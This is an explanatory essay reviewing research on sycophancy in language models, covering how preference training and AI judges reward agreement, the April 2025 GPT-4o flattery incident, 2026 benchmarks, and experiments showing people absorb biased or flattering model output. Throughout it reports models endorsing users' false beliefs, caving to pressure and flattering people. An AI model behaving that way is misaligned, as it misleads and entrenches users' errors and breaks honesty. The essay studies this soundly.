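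They also show that judges can prefer agreement in most comparisons without making the model more agreeable. Say judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The average gap in score is then

$$0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times (-2.94) \approx -0.11$$

Agreement now earns less than correction on average, so a little training makes it rarer.

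To find out which case is more common, Shapira's group took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Preference training can therefore make the same model more sycophantic about some questions and less so about others.

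The judge that scores a model's answers during training can also be an AI. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a small Llama model once with a guide that favoured the value and once with a guide that favoured its opposite. Models trained to favour the values agreed when they shouldn't have 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to favour the opposites. But the researchers had chosen values that looked likely to encourage agreement, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects.

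### Are base models already sycophantic?

Sharma's group noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so some of its sycophancy must have come from earlier training, possibly pretraining. People who talk to each other online often share opinions, so a base model continuing a conversation might make the next speaker agree because agreement is likely. That would be imitation of text, as the parrot paper would lead us to expect. If base models don't agree with users, developers must have introduced the tendency later.

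Researchers disagree about whether models start agreeing with their users in pretraining or in later training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models already echoed a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite the same study among those in which sycophancy rose with model size. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's models in 2023, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only some of the later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. One 2026 study reported that base models "barely cave", while another found that small ones gave up their answers about half the time.

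Yao and colleagues suspected that the studies were measuring different things. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. Instead of only counting changed answers, they measured how far ahead the model's own answer $a$ was of the suggested answer $s$, before and after someone suggested it:

$$\text{gap} = \ln p(a) - \ln p(s) \qquad\quad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

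A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 20%, which is a gap of 0.92. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. After further training, the model might give the two answers 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.55. The same push no longer changes its answer, so the model looks less sycophantic even though the suggestion moved it just as far. This happened in the real models too, where later training made the typical gap two to twenty times as large.

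Every base model shifted towards a suggested answer, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training rarely changed how the sources ranked by influence. However, merely mentioning B, in the sentence "One of the listed options is B", had at least half as much effect as a professor's endorsement of B. Much of the apparent deference is therefore a tendency to repeat whatever letter was in the prompt, which is as close to parroting as anything in the study.

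The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that gave usable results mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when Yao's group compared answers in which the two had been equally confident. When the user named a different answer, most of the finished assistants gave up their most confident answers nearly as often as their unsure ones, which someone weighing evidence would not do.

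So each side was probably right about what it measured. Agreement with a claim in the prompt begins in pretraining, while giving way to an objection mostly comes from later training. One weakness of the test is that base models aren't trained for conversation and may have kept their answers only because they tend to repeat a letter they have just written. The main models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

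Preference training still doesn't fully explain why models give way to users. The open models already did so after instruction tuning, before they had any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest at that stage and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. But developers often take the sample responses for instruction tuning from existing chatbots, so a model could pick up the habit by copying an older one that had learned it from judges.

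Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) present evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when models agree with a user about facts, they often aren't trying to please the user. They tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on questions the models could answer correctly. A wrong answer was far more persuasive when the prompt attributed it to a credible source than when the user suggested it. When the user and a more trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. But models followed the user more often than they followed a neutral third party, so the user had some influence of their own.

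### What happened to GPT-4o?

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT much more sycophantic with an update to GPT-4o, then its main model. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training behind the update. Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several rewards, for instance for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company didn't publish an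 experiment showing how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had probably helped cause the sycophancy. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model does better both in training and in the trial. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

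Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and treat personality problems as a reason to stop a release.

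### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited them to agree with a doubtful claim. When the models had no information about the user, they wrongly agreed in 0.2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user for whom the message was written raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older model. Using someone else's profile instead had hardly any effect.

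*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested how models respond to people describing conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high sycophancy scores. The models were generally more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

Being good at reasoning does little to stop a model from agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model did worse when the user suggested a wrong answer, and a model's performance without the suggestion poorly predicted how well it would resist. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the best performers, became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a mistaken argument written by another model.

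Small differences between benchmarks can also change which of two models looks more sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, found that how often models gave in to users depended on where the prompt placed an instruction about answer format. All the models in the audit gave in to some extent, though, so the finding that sycophancy exists is more reliable than the rankings.

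Most of these tests involve a single message or objection, but real users can keep pressing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight widely used models, adapting to the replies. They scored sycophancy separately from warmth because they thought ELEPHANT could penalise a model just for acknowledging someone's feelings. If a user says that friends humiliated them for believing the earth is flat, a good reply sympathises with them but still makes clear that the earth isn't flat. The models tended to give way under sustained pressure. When the researchers told them to put accuracy first, the models tended to become cold and dismissive instead.

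### What do the remedies cost?

The easiest way to stop a model from agreeing with mistaken users is to make it ignore users. Such a model would get a perfect score on any test in which the user is always wrong.

A model trained further on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users may also reject users' valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that when models trained this way had made a mistake and the user offered the right answer, they accepted only 27% to 47% of the corrections. Models rewarded instead for careful reasoning accepted 65% to 80% and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

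Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found the same trade-off in newer models: Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, but also harder to correct. They measured how often each model adopted an answer that contradicted its own, when the new answer was right half the time. Opus adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Sonnet in 78%. When the answer came from a source that the prompt described as reliable, Opus adopted it in 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%.

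Instructions not to be sycophantic reduced both kinds of change, even though they mentioned only the user. Switching off a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy in open models also reduced both. The parts of a model that make it follow a mistaken user seem to overlap with the parts that let it learn from a textbook or a search result in the prompt.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest changing the reward instead. Training would subtract a penalty $\lambda$ whenever the model agrees with a false belief:

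$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda \quad \text{(only if the user is wrong and the answer agrees)}$$

In the example with judges who were split 55 to 45, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the advantage, and the model would keep agreeing 20% of the time. The researchers prove that the right penalty stops agreement from growing while changing the rest of what the model learns as little as possible. But developers need to know which users are wrong and which answers agree with them, and an answer can agree just by leaving out an objection. The researchers haven't tested how well their penalty works in practice.

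The trade-off may be avoidable. Yao and colleagues wanted a model to keep a high-confidence answer when the user merely objects, to give credible sources more weight than unreliable ones, and to change its answer more readily when its confidence was low. No model in their study did all three, but each behavior appeared in at least one. The finished version of Qwen2.5, for example, usually gave way when its confidence had been low and usually kept its answer when its confidence had been high.

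### Does a parrot agree with its owner?

Sycophancy is a kind of repetition in which the model repeats the user rather than its training data. The models that endorsed wrong sums had rejected the same sums when the prompt contained no opinion, so one sentence outweighed what they had learned about arithmetic. A user's opinion could not have this effect on the hospital word-pair table, which uses only one word of context.

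A defender of the parrot description could answer that agreeing with the previous speaker is itself a common pattern in text. This explains part of the evidence well. When a base model becomes more likely to answer "B" because the prompt contains the letter B, it doesn't need to represent what the user believes.

Other forms of sycophancy require more than copying an answer from the prompt. The parrot paper denied that a language model's text is grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind. But in the early opinion tests, the user described their views, and the model had to work out which option a person with those views would choose. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* suggests that larger models may echo users more because they are better at working this out. Models also comment more kindly on a poem when the user says "I wrote this poem", although the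 prompt contains no answer to copy. In the Meta study, models agreed inappropriately in 34% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14% when the user seemed open to it.

Language models may represent their readers only crudely. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and checked that the models understood the difference. On factual questions, the user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. A person flattering a boss would probably stop once the boss couldn't hear, but these models' answers depended little on who would read them.

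## Do people take on the errors and biases of the models they use?

A model's flattery or misinformation does little harm if nobody believes it. The last of the five claims in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is that readers supply the meaning a model's text lacks, and the paper warns that they then trust the text too much. But trusting something is separate from thinking it has a mind. People trust calculators, which they don't think have minds, and they can doubt a salesperson's pitch.

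People saw minds in chatbots long before large language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by finding patterns in what the user typed and turning the user's own words into a reply. By most accounts, many early users thought ELIZA understood them, even after hearing how simple it was. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to see human traits, such as understanding or empathy, in a basic program.

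ELIZA is good evidence that people can feel understood when nothing has understood them. It is much weaker evidence about trust, because it mostly repeats the user's own words and so makes few claims that anyone could wrongly believe.

### How many people see a mind in a chatbot?

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 people in the United States about the mental states of ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% saw some possibility that it was conscious. People who used it more often were more likely to think it might be conscious.

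In the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*, Colombatto concludes that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". That is too strong, because people who see some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious may still think it probably isn't. Heavier use is linked to seeing ChatGPT as conscious, but this could be because talking to it makes it seem conscious or because people who find it lifelike talk to it more.

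In a survey of 500 US users of language models by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2025), 23% said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on a model's information, and 21% said they had felt manipulated by a model. These figures leave out mistakes that people never noticed. They also don't show whether the same people would have made fewer mistakes with a search engine, so measuring a model's influence requires an experiment with a comparison group.

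### Can a biased system make its users more biased?

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw 12 faces at a time for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier, a neural network but not a language model, on these answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

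The classifier amplified the bias because it had to give a single best guess and its training data was noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time.

Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased classifier. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's and could then change their own. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier. While they worked with it, that share of their initial answers averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% by the end. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's, so they had picked up its bias and weren't just copying. People who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no clear change.

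Glickman and Sharot also told some participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, and others that a person's answers came from an AI. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the other answer disagreed with it:

| Real source of the other answer | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 32.7% | 16.8% |
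| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Whether people deferred to an answer depended much more on its label than on its real source. They deferred to what they thought was a machine, presumably because they expected a machine to be good at the task. They may have trusted it too much, but this is almost the opposite of the ELIZA effect. The lasting change in their own judgement depended on both the label and the source. With either kind of false label, the share of "more sad" answers ended at about 55%.

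In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, working with simple, hand-written programs. One program's estimates were about 25 points too high, and people's own estimates rose by 2 points. When 50 other people worked with only this program, and for longer, their bias reached 5 points. An accurate program cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The accurate and biased programs influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

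Dots and blurred impressions of faces are easy to misjudge, so people had little reason to hold on to their own answers. Glickman and Sharot also tested something people have views about, which is what a financial manager looks like. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of one, 85% of the pictures showed white men. They then asked 100 people which of six faces, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. People chose the white man 32% of the time at first and significantly more often after seeing the generated pictures. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead didn't change.

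### Do writers and recruiters follow a slanted model?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, a language model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Ratings by 500 independent judges showed that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts. Participants' answers to a later survey also shifted, which suggests that they weren't just accepting its suggestions to save effort. Because the slant was deliberate, the experiment shows that an opinionated model can influence its users' views, but not how opinionated ordinary models are.

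Employers often rely on a person to catch biased hiring recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people, who chose candidates to interview for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates were equally qualified. Each participant made some choices without advice and others with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written in advance. In the "moderate" version, the recommendations favoured white candidates as often as real language models had in a simulation of résumé screening.

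People chose white and non-white candidates at the same rate when they had no advice or neutral advice, but when the advice was biased, they chose the group it favoured up to 90% of the time. They also followed advice that went against common stereotypes, such as recommendations favouring non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, so the advice wasn't just an excuse to act on existing prejudices. Even people who had a low opinion of the recommendations sometimes followed them.

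But the design made it easy to agree. When candidates are equally good, following the advice doesn't mean hiring someone worse, and people had only four minutes for each set of résumés. They might resist more when the advice favours someone who is clearly worse. Wilson and colleagues also found that people who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype.

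Other evidence on hiring is more mixed. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022), people received recommendations from one of three text classifiers, some of which made the final decisions more biased and others less. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the automated system's. The more the recruiters deliberated, the fairer their lists were. Human review may therefore reduce bias if reviewers have time and judge independently, but not if they glance at a recommendation and approve it.

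### What does flattery do to people?

A biased recommendation pushes everyone the same way, whereas a sycophantic model pushes each user further towards what that user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how this affects people who ask for advice about a personal conflict. The paper, published in *Science*, reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. Two of the experiments first appeared in a preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

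In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dilemma where an online forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. In the remaining experiment, people spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. The sycophantic version approved of users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic replies:

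| Experiment | Participants | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew more than the model did, but still substantial. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies.

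People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described a model that had only echoed their views as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

These experiments also test the parrot paper's explanation. If people trust fluent text because they imagine a person behind it, advice should be more persuasive when it has a warm, human-sounding style or a label saying that a person wrote it. Neither changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. People told that a reply came from an AI rated it as less trustworthy, but it affected them just as much, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on believing that a person wrote the reply.

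One weakness of these experiments is that nobody received a neutral reply, which Cheng and colleagues left out because people often took it as approval. The gap between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of it may come from people who became less sure of themselves after reading a model's criticism.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral comparison. In the first of three experiments with a total of 3,285 people, participants talked about gun control with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to validate people's views, challenge them, or do neither. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

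*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic version made people's views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and made them 4.04 points more certain. The version that challenged people made their views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. These changes are small, even though the sycophantic version was instructed to flatter.

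Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them. They also thought that these chatbots were unbiased and that the disagreeable ones were highly biased. The last experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore entrench people's opinions without complimenting them.

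A newer study found the same preference but less influence. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions given instructions that ranged from objective to extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right one 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%. But when 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, the objective one scored 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.5. The objective version also had the least satisfied users.

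People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, whichever version they talked to. This doesn't contradict Rathje's result. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people in each group, too few to reliably detect a shift of two or three points, and counting how often opinions changed doesn't show whether they became more extreme. But people lost confidence in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% for the ordinary one. Another 198 people used the models for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

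Naveed and Fain point out that they didn't vary warmth separately from agreement. People may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them rather than the disagreement itself. If so, developers could make an honest model more popular by changing how it disagrees.

### Can true statements mislead a careful reader?

Rathje's result about one-sided facts has a simple mathematical explanation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a bias in how the evidence people see is selected. A sycophantic source chooses examples as if the user's beliefs were true, instead of drawing them from the real world as an honest source would.

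Suppose a rule picks numbers from 1 to 100, and a user has to work out what the rule is. The user suspects that it picks only even numbers, when in fact it can pick any number. A sycophantic model offers examples that fit the user's guess, such as 8. If the user assumes that the real rule produced this example, its effect on the odds is

$$\frac{P(8 \mid \text{only even numbers})}{P(8 \mid \text{any number})} = \frac{1/50}{1/100} = 2$$

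Each example doubles the odds in favour of the wrong guess, so after five the odds are 32 times as high. Every example was true, since the real rule can produce 8. Five examples produced by the real rule would include an odd number 97% of the time, which would refute the guess.

The user's only mistake is a wrong assumption about where the examples came from. Someone who knew that the model chose them to fit the guess would be as unsure after seeing them as before. The United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related proof by Kartik Chandra and colleagues that even a perfectly rational person can end up with delusional beliefs after talking to a sycophantic chatbot.

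In one experiment, 557 participants tried to discover a rule about numbers. Those who used GPT with its ordinary settings became more confident over three rounds, by 5.4 points on average, but people who saw random examples of the real rule discovered it about five times as often as the GPT users. Checking the chatbot's statements one by one would not have helped, because the problem was what it left out.

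### When do models correct people instead?

Conversations with a model can also weaken false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that talking to an AI model durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They had instructed the model to argue against a theory that the person believed.

The same influence can also help people. Glickman and Sharot's accurate program improved people's estimates, and Rathje's disagreeable chatbot made their views less extreme. People moved towards whatever the system presented, so the result depended on whether it was accurate and whether it showed them evidence against their own view. Trusting a system isn't a mistake in itself, since someone who ignored the accurate program would have made less accurate estimates.

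The parrot paper's warning is right in a narrower sense, since people are bad at telling when a system deserves their trust. Participants underestimated the effect of the biased dot program and thought a chatbot was unbiased when it agreed with them. But the results on conspiracy theories are a problem for the idea that readers supply all the meaning. If readers found only their own ideas in the text, it should have confirmed the theories they already believed. Bender could reply that people wrote the original evidence and the model only passed it on, but the readers still took in something they hadn't supplied themselves.

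These cases also differ in whether people can choose their chatbot. A researcher can assign people to a chatbot that argues with them, but outside an experiment they can stop using it. Rathje's participants chose the flattering chatbots when given the choice, and Cheng's were less willing to return to a critical one. So a model that corrects people well in a study may reach few of the people who most need correcting.

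### What could years of use do?

Most of these experiments lasted one session, and Cheng's group measured what people intended to do rather than whether they later apologised. Nearly all the participants in the studies of sycophancy were in the United States. The results show that one conversation can change people's answers, but we can't estimate the effect of a thousand conversations by multiplying that change by a thousand.

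The effect might grow over time. In the face experiment, people became steadily more biased over 300 rounds. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's tendencies over long periods, strengthening harmful beliefs while the user becomes more isolated and more attached to the chatbot. Their theory describes how such cases might develop, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

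The effect might also level off or fade. In the same face experiment, people had a slight bias at the start of their practice rounds and lost it without any help. Outside the laboratory, people have friends who disagree with them, and someone who never gets an apology may well complain. Regular users may learn to discount a chatbot's praise.

Comparing heavy users with light users can't show whether chatbots change people's beliefs or relationships, because people who already feel lonely or certain of their views may use chatbots more. A better study would randomly assign people to a more or less sycophantic version of the same chatbot for several months, then check their beliefs and relationships after they stop using it.
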